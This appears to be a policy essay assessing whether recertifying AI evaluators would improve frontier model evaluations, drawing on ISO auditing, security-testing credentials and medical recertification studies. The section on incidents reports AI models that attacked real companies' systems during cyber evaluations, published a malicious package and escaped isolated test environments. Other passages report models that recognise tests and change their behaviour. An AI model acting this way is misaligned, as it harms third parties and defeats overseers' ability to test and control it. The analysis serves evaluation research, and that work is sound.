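ISO requires auditors to keep their knowledge current "through ongoing professional development and audits," and the certification body must be able to show up-to-date records of this. Where applicable, it must also show that another competent auditor has watched them at work. A witnessed audit is a better practical assessment than a multiple-choice exam because the observer can see which documents the auditor asks for and which answers they accept too easily. But ISO sets no interval for repeating witnessed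 audits, and its competence rules include no periodic examination.

The standard also requires more access to evidence than most AI evaluators can insist on. Before the audit, the client must disclose whether it will withhold any confidential records. If the certification body decides that it cannot audit the system adequately without them, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access. Under a similar rule, METR might have seen the full record of Anthropic's follow-up conversations instead of summaries.

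Even a very good audit under ISO/IEC 42001 does not establish whether a model is dangerous. Suppose a developer has a policy of testing every new model for help with biological weapons. A management system auditor would check that the policy exists, that someone is responsible for it, that staff ran the tests and kept the records, and that managers responded to the results. An evaluator would try to get that help from the model. If the developer's testers had given up after a few simple prompts, their conclusion could be wrong even though the records were complete. A good auditor might suspect this, but only someone who knows how to draw out a model's abilities could demonstrate it.

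Brown draws the same distinction. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an organisation's management system meets the standard, but a company with excellent paperwork can still deploy a biased hiring model. ISO/IEC 42006 requires each certificate to state that it does not authorise product labelling, so a developer should not use one to advertise a model as certified.

An auditor whom Groves and colleagues interviewed made a more basic complaint, that a company can meet some of the criteria in ISO/IEC 42001 "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount." Other interviewees similarly criticized standards that cover whether a process exists but not how well it works. Retesting auditors on criteria like these would keep them fluent in the standard but would not make the standard more demanding.

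The same weakness has already appeared in audits under Europe's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to have independent audits, including of their recommendation and moderation algorithms. According to Brown, large accountancy firms handled the procedural questions well, but the field was not ready to judge how the algorithms behaved. Hardly any agreed criteria existed, so each firm had to write its own. Brown is not a neutral witness, because his company does this kind of auditing and lobbied for the framework that the EU adopted, but he is describing his own industry as unprepared.

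He concludes that AI auditing can borrow its professional rules from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside financial accounts, which already covers independence, evidence and how an auditor should word an opinion. AI auditing still lacks agreed criteria for a model's behaviour, ways to judge evidence from systems that answer differently each time, and people who combine auditing and technical skill. These gaps matter for recertification because an examiner needs questions with settled answers. PECB can write 80 questions about ISO/IEC 42001 because the standard has numbered clauses, but there is no equivalent text on how hard evaluators should try to get a model to do something dangerous before concluding that it can't.

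### What penetration testers have to prove

Security testing is the closest established trade to attacking a model for hidden weaknesses, and its best-known certificate is the OSCP, from the security training company OffSec. Candidates have just under 24 hours to break into a set of machines on a practice network, then another 24 hours to write a report explaining how they did it. The exam therefore tests persistence and clear reporting as well as knowledge of attack methods.

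The OSCP does not expire, but in November 2024 OffSec began also giving everyone who passed the exam the OSCP+, which lapses after three years. Under the rules introduced then, holders can keep the OSCP+ by passing a recertification exam, passing one of several other OffSec exams or completing a continuing education programme. OffSec presented the OSCP+ as a sign that the holder's skills were current.

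This arrangement avoids some of the trouble with recertification. An experienced tester who refuses to sit another exam keeps the OSCP and can keep working, while a client who cares about recent skills can ask for the OSCP+. However, holders can renew the OSCP+ through continuing education, so a current one doesn't prove that its holder has passed a test in the last three years.

CREST, a non-profit body that began in the UK, accredits security testing firms and certifies individual testers. Its entry-level exam tests knowledge, and its higher penetration testing exams include hands-on attacks. The certificates have traditionally lasted three years, after which testers have had to sit an exam again. This retesting is much closer to the proposal for AI evaluators than anything PECB, ISACA or the IAPP requires of AI auditors.

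The UK government has also used such exams to decide who can lead some security tests. Its National Cyber Security Centre runs a scheme called CHECK, which approves companies to test the systems of government bodies and critical infrastructure. A qualified team leader has to direct the work, so a company that loses its only qualified leader cannot send an unqualified tester instead. Leaders traditionally qualified through a practical exam from CREST or another recognised body, and they had to keep that qualification current. More recently, the scheme has moved towards professional titles from the UK Cyber Security Council, which assess a person's wider experience and conduct.

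There seem to be no published studies showing that people with these certificates find more flaws than uncertified testers with similar experience, or comparing testers who must requalify with those who need not. Even if certified testers did find more flaws, this could be a selection effect, since people willing to spend a day and a night breaking into practice machines are probably keener than average to begin with. A fair comparison would give both groups the same network with the same planted flaws and account for their earlier experience.

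The security exams are better evidence that a useful practical test is possible, but a similar test would be harder to write for AI evaluators. On a practice network, the examiner knows where the weaknesses are, and a candidate either gets control of a machine or doesn't. When an evaluator fails to get dangerous behaviour out of a frontier model, the model may be safe, or the evaluator may not have tried the right approach. An examiner would need a model with known weaknesses, and would have to replace it once candidates had learned what to look for.

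### What practitioners expect from certification

*Going pro?* is still the fullest account of what people in the field think of AI audit credentials. Groves and colleagues conducted its semi-structured interviews between November 2024 and February 2025 with people from audit firms, groups that evaluate models, standards bodies, and firms that offer training or certification. The interviewees included the heads of BABL AI and ForHumanity and METR's head of policy.

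Nearly all of the study's participants thought that some form of certification or accreditation would help, though several worked for organisations that sell it. They expected it to help practitioners show clients the quality of their work, and some thought it would also help smaller firms enter the market. The study includes no claim that certification improves audits, and it could not have established this because it did not compare the work of certified and uncertified auditors.

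The interviewees' doubts are more informative, since some went against their own interests. One interviewee who was invested in certification admitted that some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real ability, and that it is hard to tell which is which. The Lead Auditor certificates are an example, since they have nearly the same name but different exams and prices. A buyer who can't judge an audit usually can't judge the auditor's exam either, so the credential may only replace the problem of judging the audit with that of judging the exam.

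Groves and colleagues also warn that certification could make things worse. Someone with a general AI audit certificate might assume they are qualified to assess systems in medicine or finance, and might pass one that is dangerous there. The same could happen with frontier models. An auditor with a current certificate in AI management systems might accept a developer's weak test for cyberattack skills because the exam didn't cover what a strong one looks like, and renewing the certificate would only make them more confident.

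A narrower certificate would avoid this but would go out of date sooner. One interviewee said that a scheme has to be general enough to still show competence as the field changes, yet specific enough to be meaningful. One participant suggested separate levels for newcomers and experienced practitioners. The study's proposed tracks, such as technical testing, risk management and legal evaluation, would also reduce the burden of retesting. If methods for evaluating AI agents changed, only people certified in the relevant track would need a new test, not those who audit a company's governance.

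Groves and colleagues point out that a certification scheme designed for outside auditors may not suit a developer's internal staff, who do a different job. They also ask whether the AI systems that now carry out many evaluations should be certified, and by whom. If software runs most of the tests and grades the answers, a person's exam result is weaker evidence of an evaluation's quality. The examiner would then have to test whether candidates can spot the software's grading errors.

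Two of the interviewees wanted regulators to act against certified people who break professional rules or no longer have the qualities that earned them the credential. That would check competence between renewals. PECB already allows for something similar by suspending holders, but it relies on serious complaints to do so, much as California's register relies on complaints.

*Going pro?* mentions periodic recertification with approval, citing toxicology, where professionals recertify every five years, as an example AI assurance could follow. It offers no evidence that the five-year cycle has made toxicologists better at their jobs. Unlike toxicologists, AI auditors also face a new generation of models every few months.

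## What goes wrong in frontier AI evaluations, and would better-qualified people prevent it?

An evaluation can mislead people for at least five reasons. The evaluators may lack a skill, have out-of-date knowledge, have too little access or time, or depend on the developer for money, future work or jobs. Or nobody may yet know how to measure what the evaluators want to measure. Recertification directly addresses only the first two problems, so its value depends on how many serious failures they cause.

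| Cause | Example | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing skill | A tester doesn't check that a task has a solution | Training, careful hiring, tests of competence |
| Out-of-date knowledge | A tester uses methods meant for chatbots on an AI agent | Regular practice, retraining, recertification |
| Too little access or time | An auditor gets summaries instead of records | Contract terms or a legal right to information |
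| Dependence on the developer | An evaluator softens a finding to win the next contract | Rules on payment, job moves and who picks the evaluator |
| A gap in the science | Nobody can tell whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test | Research |

Nobody appears to have counted failures in frontier AI evaluations by cause. The best evidence is a handful of well-documented cases, and most of those have more than one cause.

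### Tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered the incidents that METR agreed to investigate. Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to get into a machine on a practice network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. Neither firm knew that the connection was open.

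In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. The model had trouble reaching the fictional company, so it attacked the real one and got into a database. In another, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In July, Anthropic found three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs. That search missed a fourth, from January, which Anthropic found only in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

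A tester who had recently passed an exam might still have missed this. Checking that a sealed network is actually sealed is basic work, and Anthropic accepts that validating the connections beforehand or watching the logs live would have helped to expose the problem sooner. An examiner could easily test this skill by leaving one connection open on a practice network and seeing whether candidates find it before they start. But staff at both firms probably knew how to make the check. A certificate shows that someone can do it, but doesn't guarantee that they will do it on a busy day or that anyone has been assigned to do it.

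As a remedy, Anthropic has asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation, confirm that each task has a solution, and monitor the model's actions as it works (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Checking the isolation before every evaluation protects against an open connection much better than an exam every three years.

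Outdated knowledge may have contributed too. None of the prompts stated which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic now advises testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. Someone who qualified in 2025 might not have learned this. Recertification would eventually have spread the lesson, but Anthropic published its advice a month after disclosing the incidents.

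Anthropic also misinterpreted the evidence. In July it wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. In September it said it regretted making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed." Its researchers had rerun parts of the PyPI transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model, Claude Mythos 5, had largely carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers already knew that a model's written reasoning may not fully explain its actions, so a refresher exam would have taught them little. Anthropic says it made the error because it wanted to disclose quickly.

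Anthropic's pre-release tests had not shown that a model might behave this badly. Nobody there had tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution, though the company has since added one. Such a test is hard to think of before an incident reveals the need for it, and an exam mostly tests candidates on what the examiners have already thought of.

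Two incidents at other organisations had different causes. OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave it internet access. A better-qualified tester might have planned for either possibility, but only the connection that Anthropic and Irregular left open by mistake resulted from a plain lapse in checking.

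### Faulty tests and clumsy questions

Errors in benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which evaluators score models, are more clearly a matter of skill. In SWE-bench Verified, models propose fixes to programming problems from open-source projects, and automated tests check whether the fixes work. Epoch AI, a research group, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) that OpenAI declared the benchmark had lost its value. Many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, and some of the problems had appeared in models' training data.

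Suppose that 10 of a benchmark's 100 tasks have tests that reject correct answers. A model that can solve 40% of the tasks will score about 36, and few people will notice the missing four points. A model that can solve every task will score 90, and all of its apparent failures will be errors in the benchmark. So the errors matter more as models improve. They also understate dangerous abilities, which is worse in a safety evaluation than overstating them.

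*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents, whose apparent failures may come from an ambiguous task or from broken software around the model. People can learn to look for such faults, and an examiner could plant some in a test. But the benchmark is called "Verified" because professional software developers had already checked its problems, and these qualified people still missed faults. Finding out whether a model saw the problems in training requires access to the training data, which the model's developer controls.

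Anthropic had similar trouble with the exercises it uses to train models. In April 2026 it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% for faults such as broken tasks or ways to cheat. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, which left flawed exercises in use for longer. A practical assessment would suit this job because an examiner could give reviewers a batch of flagged exercises, some sound and some broken, and count their mistakes. But the company was producing exercises faster than it could vet them, so the reviewers may have lacked time as well as judgement.

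Poorly chosen questions can also distort a result. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether models admit to being AI, using questions that people had written in many ways. Wording explained 26–37% of the variation in the answers, while the model explained only 10–18%. An evaluator who tried a single wording could easily have ranked the models in the wrong order. Anyone with good training in experimental design would know to vary the wording.

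Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 spotted a test of whether it would flatter users' political views and asked the testers to be honest about their intentions. The evaluators called the test "somewhat clumsy." Better-written tests would help, but probably less each year as models get better at recognising them.

### Models that respond to the tester

Some problems would remain even if every evaluator were excellent. In August 2026 Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, working with the nonprofit lab Transluce, reported that models behave differently depending on whom they think they are talking to. They gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities, including well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities and ordinary Americans.

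The average differences were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. The differences were larger for some individuals. Claude was 7.3 percentage points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they seemed to come from Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training at Anthropic. Of 24 models tested from six families, 22 reported lower confidence in their own behaviour with her than with ordinary users.

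Many evaluators fill their tests with invented people and companies, so they could miss behaviour that appears only with real, recognisable ones. An evaluator who has read the study can vary the names and look for differences. But the researchers do not know why the effect is so strong for particular people, and it varies between models. On GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the biggest shift came with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Askell ranked 45th. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*.

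The researchers found nothing obviously harmful in the settings they tried, so this is more a warning about method than a failure that hurt anyone. The same may not be true of models that recognise tests in general. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for outside clients, points out that a model capable of deception could behave well whenever it recognised a test and act differently in use. To address this, Apollo proposes giving outside evaluators deeper access, including to the model's internal workings.

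Even familiar techniques can stop working this way. Testers sometimes insert text into a conversation as if the model had written it, to see how the model continues. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, spotted 9–35% of the insertions that went against its preferences, so a tester could perform the technique perfectly and still get a distorted answer.

Experts also disagree about the remedy. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must find a way to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objected that having people review randomly sampled interactions does not reveal new problems before they happen. Examiners would therefore have no agreed answer for marking a question about how to handle a model that recognises tests.

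Leading researchers see similar problems across the wider field. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that common benchmarks often fail to measure what people think they measure, and that testing case by case rarely scales. They work at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and several universities, and are the sort of people who would write a recertification exam. The exam could not fix problems that they have not solved themselves.

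### Access, time and dependence

Developers also limit what outside evaluators can do. Brundage and colleagues observe that when an assessment uses non-public information, developers can substantially influence its timing, its scope and whether it is published. Chiodo argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors mainly need access to people.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. This would improve access but could make the evaluators less independent. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture," meaning that the evaluators would come to think like the staff around them.

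*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, states that frontier AI companies should not own or govern evaluators' organisations, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the forum's separate independence standard is much too weak. He says that its employment check misses recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard cannot stop evaluators from worrying about whether the company will invite them back.

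Bak-Coleman is a harsh critic of the forum, but almost anyone would consider a pending job offer from the company under review a conflict of interest. Recertification would not address that conflict, and it might make the problem slightly worse, since a current certificate in a scarce skill would make its holder more attractive to developers.

Certification would not stop a developer from choosing its own evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select. Certification would raise the minimum standard among evaluators, but if 30 firms held a current certificate, a developer could still hire the most lenient of them.

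The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, takes a similarly broad view of what makes outside assessment work. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it identifies eight necessary factors and stresses how hard it is to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. In a companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), it warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

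More capable assessors would help with overlooked risks, but the other dangers depend mainly on what the rules require and whom they serve. The group's example is a 2021 New York City law that mandates audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, and better auditors could not have widened it. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote both pieces, has also argued that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

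Brundage and colleagues list eight principles for auditing frontier AI: the risks in scope, a view of the whole company, levels of assurance, access, continuous monitoring, independent experts, rigour and clear reporting. One principle calls for expertise alongside independence, and rigour also depends heavily on skill, because auditors have to choose methods that measure the right thing. The other six depend mostly on the audit's terms, though a skilled auditor would carry them out better. Counting principles is a crude way to weigh them, but it suggests that even people who want certified auditors expect most of the improvement to come from changes other than better-qualified auditors.

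### How fast the work changes

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, gives a rough idea of how fast frontier AI is changing. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, it would rise by about 42 points during a three-year credential, such as PECB's Lead Auditor certificate. For comparison, Epoch AI reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record, five points above the previous best model.

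The index measures what models can do, so its 42-point rise does not show how much of an evaluator's training has become useless. Changes in the tests are better evidence. Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises. Within a year and a half it was also using CyberGym and ExploitBench, which measure whether a model can find new security flaws. Someone who had learned only to run and interpret Cybench would have been poorly prepared for those tests.

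Ways of interpreting a model's behaviour can become outdated just as quickly. Zhong and colleagues found signs that the model had recognised the user in 30% of the written reasoning they examined from Claude Opus 4.5. In Opus 4.7, two versions later, they found such signs in less than 2%, although the user's identity still changed the model's behaviour. An evaluator who had learned to take the absence of these signs as reassuring would have been roughly right about Opus 4.5 but badly wrong about Opus 4.7.

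Attack techniques, software tools and particular test sets all go out of date like this. Experimental design, statistics and the ability to judge evidence last much longer. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) recommends asking what someone claims about an AI system, what they tested, and what evidence shows that the test supports the claim. Those questions would have been just as useful for judging a drug trial in 1990. METR's criticism of Anthropic's employee survey also relied on knowledge that survey researchers have had for decades. The habit of resisting client pressure doesn't go out of date either, though an exam can hardly measure it.

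Periodic recertification is a poor fit for both the lasting and the fast-changing skills evaluators need. A demanding entry test could cover the lasting skills, which people who use them every week are unlikely to lose. The fast-changing skills need attention far more often than every three years. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

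A repeat test would be most useful for changes that take a year or two and alter the whole job, such as the move from chatbots to agents. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), reporting on a workshop held by the Brookings Institution and Carnegie Mellon University, conclude that many existing evaluation practices are ill-suited to AI that acts on its own over time. An evaluator trained on chatbots may never have had to isolate a network or watch a model work for 30 hours. A practical assessment could reveal that gap, whatever the interval between tests.

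### What access is worth without competence

Advocates of recertification can fairly reply that access and independence achieve little if evaluators lack the skill to use them. Anthropic had complete access to its own test transcripts and still overlooked a break-in for about seven months. An independent evaluator who mistakes a broken test for a weak model will honestly report that a dangerous model is safe. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because auditors cannot check work that none of them understands. Audit teams still need these people even though a shortage makes them hard to find.

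European officials also treat competence and independence as separate requirements. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (October 2026) reports on a workshop where the Commission's AI Office presented a proposed system for scoring outside evaluators on both. Evaluators should understand the risk in question, know how to evaluate models, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. A system like this could show when an evaluator scores high on independence but low on skill.

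How much better skills would help depends on how skilled evaluators already are, and on whether they have access and can report what they find. Suppose evaluators have a 50% chance of getting the right access, an 80% chance of having the skill to find a serious flaw and a 50% chance of being free to report it. If they need all three to expose the flaw, and the chances are independent, they will expose it 20% of the time. Raising the chance that they have the skill to 95% would increase this to about 24%, while raising the chance of access to 80% would increase it to 32%. But if the chance that they have the skill were only 20%, they would expose the flaw just 20% of the time even with guaranteed access and freedom to report.

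The numbers are invented, and in practice a skilled evaluator is also better at noticing missing evidence and demanding it. But they illustrate how competence could matter more as the other obstacles fall. If access and freedom to report both rose to 90%, the same improvement in skill would raise the chance of exposing the flaw from about 65% to 77%, a gain of 12 points instead of four. So the case for testing evaluators would get stronger if companies opened up as Amodei proposes. Supporters of recertification would still need to show that repeated tests improve skill more than careful hiring, a hard entry exam or regular work on new models.

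## Does recertifying doctors improve care?

American medicine has retested its specialists for decades, and it probably has more evidence on recertification than any other profession. US doctors need a state licence to practise. Board certification is an extra credential in a specialty, and about 70% of hospitals require it of the doctors who treat patients there. The 24 member boards of the American Board of Medical Specialties certify nearly a million doctors (ABMS, 2024).

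One of them, the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), certifies internists, who diagnose and treat illness in adults. Certificates it issued before 1990 last for life, but those issued since then expired after ten years unless the doctor passed another exam. Researchers can therefore compare doctors who trained at almost the same time but worked under different rules. Few lifetime holders complicated the comparison by taking the exam voluntarily. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* (Buscemi, Wang and colleagues, 2013) cites a figure of less than 1%. Of the 26 members of ABIM's own board who had lifetime certificates in June 2012, only six had recertified in internal medicine.

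The evidence bears on two separate questions: whether doctors who do well on the exam give better care, and whether making doctors take the exam improves the care they give. A recertification exam could identify weak doctors yet leave patients no better off, just as an eye test identifies people who see badly but helps them only if they then get glasses.

### From one exam a decade to thirty questions a quarter

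At first, recertification meant one long exam every ten years. In 2000 the boards adopted maintenance of certification (MOC), which kept the exam and added requirements on professional conduct, learning and improving one's practice. Many doctors resented the cost and time, and the ten-year gap between exams did little to encourage steady study. Buscemi and colleagues note that about three-quarters of ABIM's doctors started the process in the ninth year.

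The boards have since moved to much more frequent tests with feedback. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Rottman, Caddick and colleagues, 2023) calls this longitudinal assessment. The anaesthesiology board began a pilot in 2014, and by 2021 every board had adopted some alternative to the single exam. ABIM introduced its version, the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment, in 2022. According to ABIM (2025), doctors answer up to 30 questions a quarter and may look things up. They learn immediately whether each answer was right and get an explanation with references. After five years and up to 600 questions, ABIM tells them whether they have passed.

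ABIM reports that by August 2026, more than 92,000 doctors were using the new assessment, and 85% of doctors due for a test that year had chosen it over the ten-year exam.

The new format draws on memory research. People remember more when they retrieve a fact than when they reread it, especially if similar questions come back at intervals and topics are mixed. ABMS contrasts this with the "binge-and-purge" learning that a single exam encourages. Boards can also use frequent questions to tell doctors about new developments. When the Zika virus appeared, the obstetrics board used its assessment to send doctors information about it and then check whether they had learned it. An exam every ten years could not have done that, nor could one on the three-year cycle common among AI audit credentials.

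However, the format is a slow safeguard, because a doctor who does badly from the first quarter finds out within months but keeps the certificate until the five years are up. The boards have put learning ahead of removing weak doctors quickly, and an AI scheme would have to choose between the same two priorities.

A recertification scheme would also have to decide whether to test people on things they no longer do. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical knowledge decline*, compared physician assistants' results on their first certification exam and on a renewal assessment six years later. They hypothesized that people lose the knowledge they seldom use, so the decline depends on how close the questions are to their daily work. If so, part of the decline a general exam detects may do patients little harm. ABIM offers specialists assessments with more questions from their own area, such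 as particular branches of cancer medicine.

### Do doctors who score well give better care?

ABIM's researchers published an early test of this in 2008. They divided internists into four equal groups by their scores on the renewal exam and looked at the care their patients received under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. The study covered 3,602 doctors and 220,000 patients, and three of its authors worked for ABIM, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

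Patients with diabetes had 17% higher odds of receiving the recommended tests if their doctor scored in the top quarter rather than the bottom quarter. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 7% to 27%. Women with top-quarter doctors had 14% higher odds of having a mammogram (95% interval 8% to 21%). Cholesterol testing for patients with heart disease did not differ between the two groups. Even doctors with very high scores met all three diabetes standards for only 40% of their patients, as Buscemi and colleagues point out, so knowledge alone was often not enough to meet the standards.

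The same researchers also compared doctors who had taken the exam with doctors who had not, and found no difference in care. They suggested this was because the two groups had scored about equally well on their first certification exam, years earlier. So a patient could have learned something from a doctor's score, but not from whether the doctor had taken the exam. Patients see only whether a doctor is certified, not the score.

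A much larger ABIM study from 2018 did look at whether doctors passed, following 47,971 internists who first certified between 1990 and 2003. State medical boards later disciplined those who had not passed the renewal exam within ten years at about twice the rate of those who had (hazard ratio 2.09, interval 1.83 to 2.39). The researchers, all ABIM employees, adjusted for age, sex, training, the doctor's record on the first exam and how strict each state was. They also excluded anyone disciplined before the ten years were up, because disciplined doctors may not take the exam, and including them would have made the link look stronger than it was.

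Knowledge, or something that goes with it, seems to matter, so the exam probably does more than separate conscientious doctors, who turn up for it, from careless ones. In the study, doctors who took the exam and failed were disciplined at about the same rate as those who never took it, so turning up alone was not associated with less discipline. Among those who took it, discipline became steadily rarer as scores rose.

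But the study could not show that passing prevents misconduct. Illness, drinking or an overloaded practice could make a doctor both fail an exam and harm a patient. Boards also disciplined only about 2% of the whole group, so even at double that rate, the great majority of doctors who had not passed kept a clean record. A state that removed everyone who had not passed would have lost many doctors with clean records for each one who was disciplined.

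That study also found no detectable relation between the number of continuing education hours a state requires of doctors and their risk of being disciplined (a hazard ratio of 1.02). This matters for AI credentials because PECB, ISACA and the IAPP all renew theirs mainly by hours.

### What the newest studies add

In June 2025, *JAMA Internal Medicine* published the first study to compare doctors' scores on ABIM's new assessment with their patients' outcomes. It covered more than 260,000 hospital stays under more than 4,000 hospitalists, internists who care for hospital patients. Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter had 4.1 fewer deaths per 1,000 stays within seven days of admission. That is about 8% fewer, which implies roughly 49 deaths per 1,000 stays rather than 53. These patients were also 5% less likely to return to hospital within a week of going home.

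*Marketing Disguised as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved*, a Sensible Medicine commentary by a doctor who opposes ABIM's programme, lists the study's weaknesses. The study counted deaths in the two years before the doctors began the new assessment, and covered only doctors who had chosen it. The confidence interval for the difference in deaths ran from 0.5 to 7.7 per 1,000, so the true difference could be trivial. The study found no difference in 30-day readmissions or length of stay. Three of its authors worked for ABIM.

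The last point means that the assessment could not have saved these patients' lives, since the doctors had not yet taken it. It is a weaker objection to the claim that scores reflect quality, because if a doctor's knowledge changes slowly, a 2022 score should still partly reflect their work in 2021. The commentary's stronger objection is that hospitalists' knowledge alone probably does not explain the gap, because specialists, nurses and the patient's condition also affect who dies within a week.

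Its figures also show similar results for the top three quarters of doctors, which neither side makes much of. Compared with patients of doctors who scored in the bottom quarter, patients of those in the second and third quarters had 3.8 and 3.9 fewer deaths per 1,000, and patients of those in the top quarter had 4.1 fewer. If the result is real, the assessment separated the weakest quarter from the other doctors but could not rank the others. That is what a certifier needs from a pass mark, but it means a high score is little evidence that a doctor is better than one with a middling score.

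It is less clear how much of this signal comes from retesting. In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) found that patients of newly trained hospitalists who scored in the top quarter on their first certification exam had about 8% lower seven-day mortality than patients of those in the bottom quarter. The difference was nearly the same for the renewal assessment. The two studies covered different doctors, so the match may be a coincidence, but it could also mean that the scores reflect lasting ability. If so, a hard entry exam would supply most of the information, and repeating it would add little.

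Studies of how doctors respond to new evidence make a better case for retesting, since recertification is supposed to check whether doctors keep up. As guidelines began to discourage routine opioids for back pain, doctors with high scores on ABIM's renewal exam prescribed fewer of them than doctors with low scores, according to research described by ABMS. ABIM reports that endocrinologists who scored well on the new assessment were also more likely to prescribe a recommended class of diabetes drugs after a change in the guidelines.

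ABIM's *Study associates higher LKA scores with lower use of low-value services* (July 2026) reports on the latest large study, which covered 7,089 internists and nearly 900,000 Medicare patients. Among patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter, 28.6% received at least one of 25 services that rarely help, such as prostate cancer screening for men over 75, compared with 31% among patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. ABIM gives the relative difference, nearly 8%, but the absolute gap is 2.4 percentage points. The lead author leaves open whether doctors who raise their scores will then order fewer of these services. The lead and senior authors work for ABIM, and a third author has taken consulting fees from it.

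A review in *Academic Medicine*, which ABIM summarised in August 2026, drew on 44 studies of more than a million doctors in several countries. Better exam results were associated with better prescribing, lower patient mortality and fewer complaints. ABIM stresses that the review was independent of it, but some of the reviewers came from the Medical Council of Canada, which runs licensing exams itself. The review covered licensing and first certification as well as renewal. It strengthens the case that medical exams measure something real, but it did not examine whether repeating them helps.

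### Does the requirement itself improve care?

To find out whether recertification improves care, researchers have to compare doctors who must recertify with doctors who don't have to, regardless of who actually recertifies. Two studies in a December 2014 issue of the journal *JAMA* came close to doing this.

Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2014), in *Association Between Imposition of a Maintenance of Certification Requirement and Ambulatory Care-Sensitive Hospitalizations*, compared 956 internists who certified in 1991, and so had to renew in 2001, with 974 who certified in 1989, before the rules changed in 1990, and never had to renew. The first group treated about 84,000 Medicare patients in the sample and the second about 70,000. The main measure was hospital stays that good outpatient care can often prevent.

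| | Before renewal (1999–2000) | After renewal (2002–2005) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventable stays per 1,000 patients a year, doctors who had to renew | 37.9 | 61.8 | 23.9 |
| The same, doctors with lifetime certificates | 37.0 | 61.4 | 24.4 |
| Cost per patient a year, doctors who had to renew | $5,157 | $7,633 | $2,476 |
| The same, doctors with lifetime certificates | $5,133 | $7,793 | $2,660 |

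Preventable hospital stays and costs rose in both groups because the patients were getting older, so the useful comparison is how much they rose in each group. Before adjustment, stays rose by 0.5 per 1,000 less among patients whose doctors had to renew, and costs rose by $184 less. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, stays rose by 0.1 per 1,000 more among those patients, with a confidence interval from 1.7 fewer to 1.9 more. Costs rose by $167 less, about 2.5% of the average cost, with a confidence interval from $63.50 to $270.50 less.

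So the requirement had no visible effect on these hospital stays, and it probably didn't reduce them by more than about 3%. It may have saved some money. *Physician Maintenance of Certification Linked to Decreased Health Care Costs* (2014) quotes the researchers as concluding that their results "neither rule out nor support" an effect on quality. They wanted studies of measures that the exam was more likely to influence. That is fair, since a hospital stay depends on much besides one doctor's knowledge. But the negative finding deserves extra weight because some of the researchers were ABIM employees, who had reason to hope for a better result.

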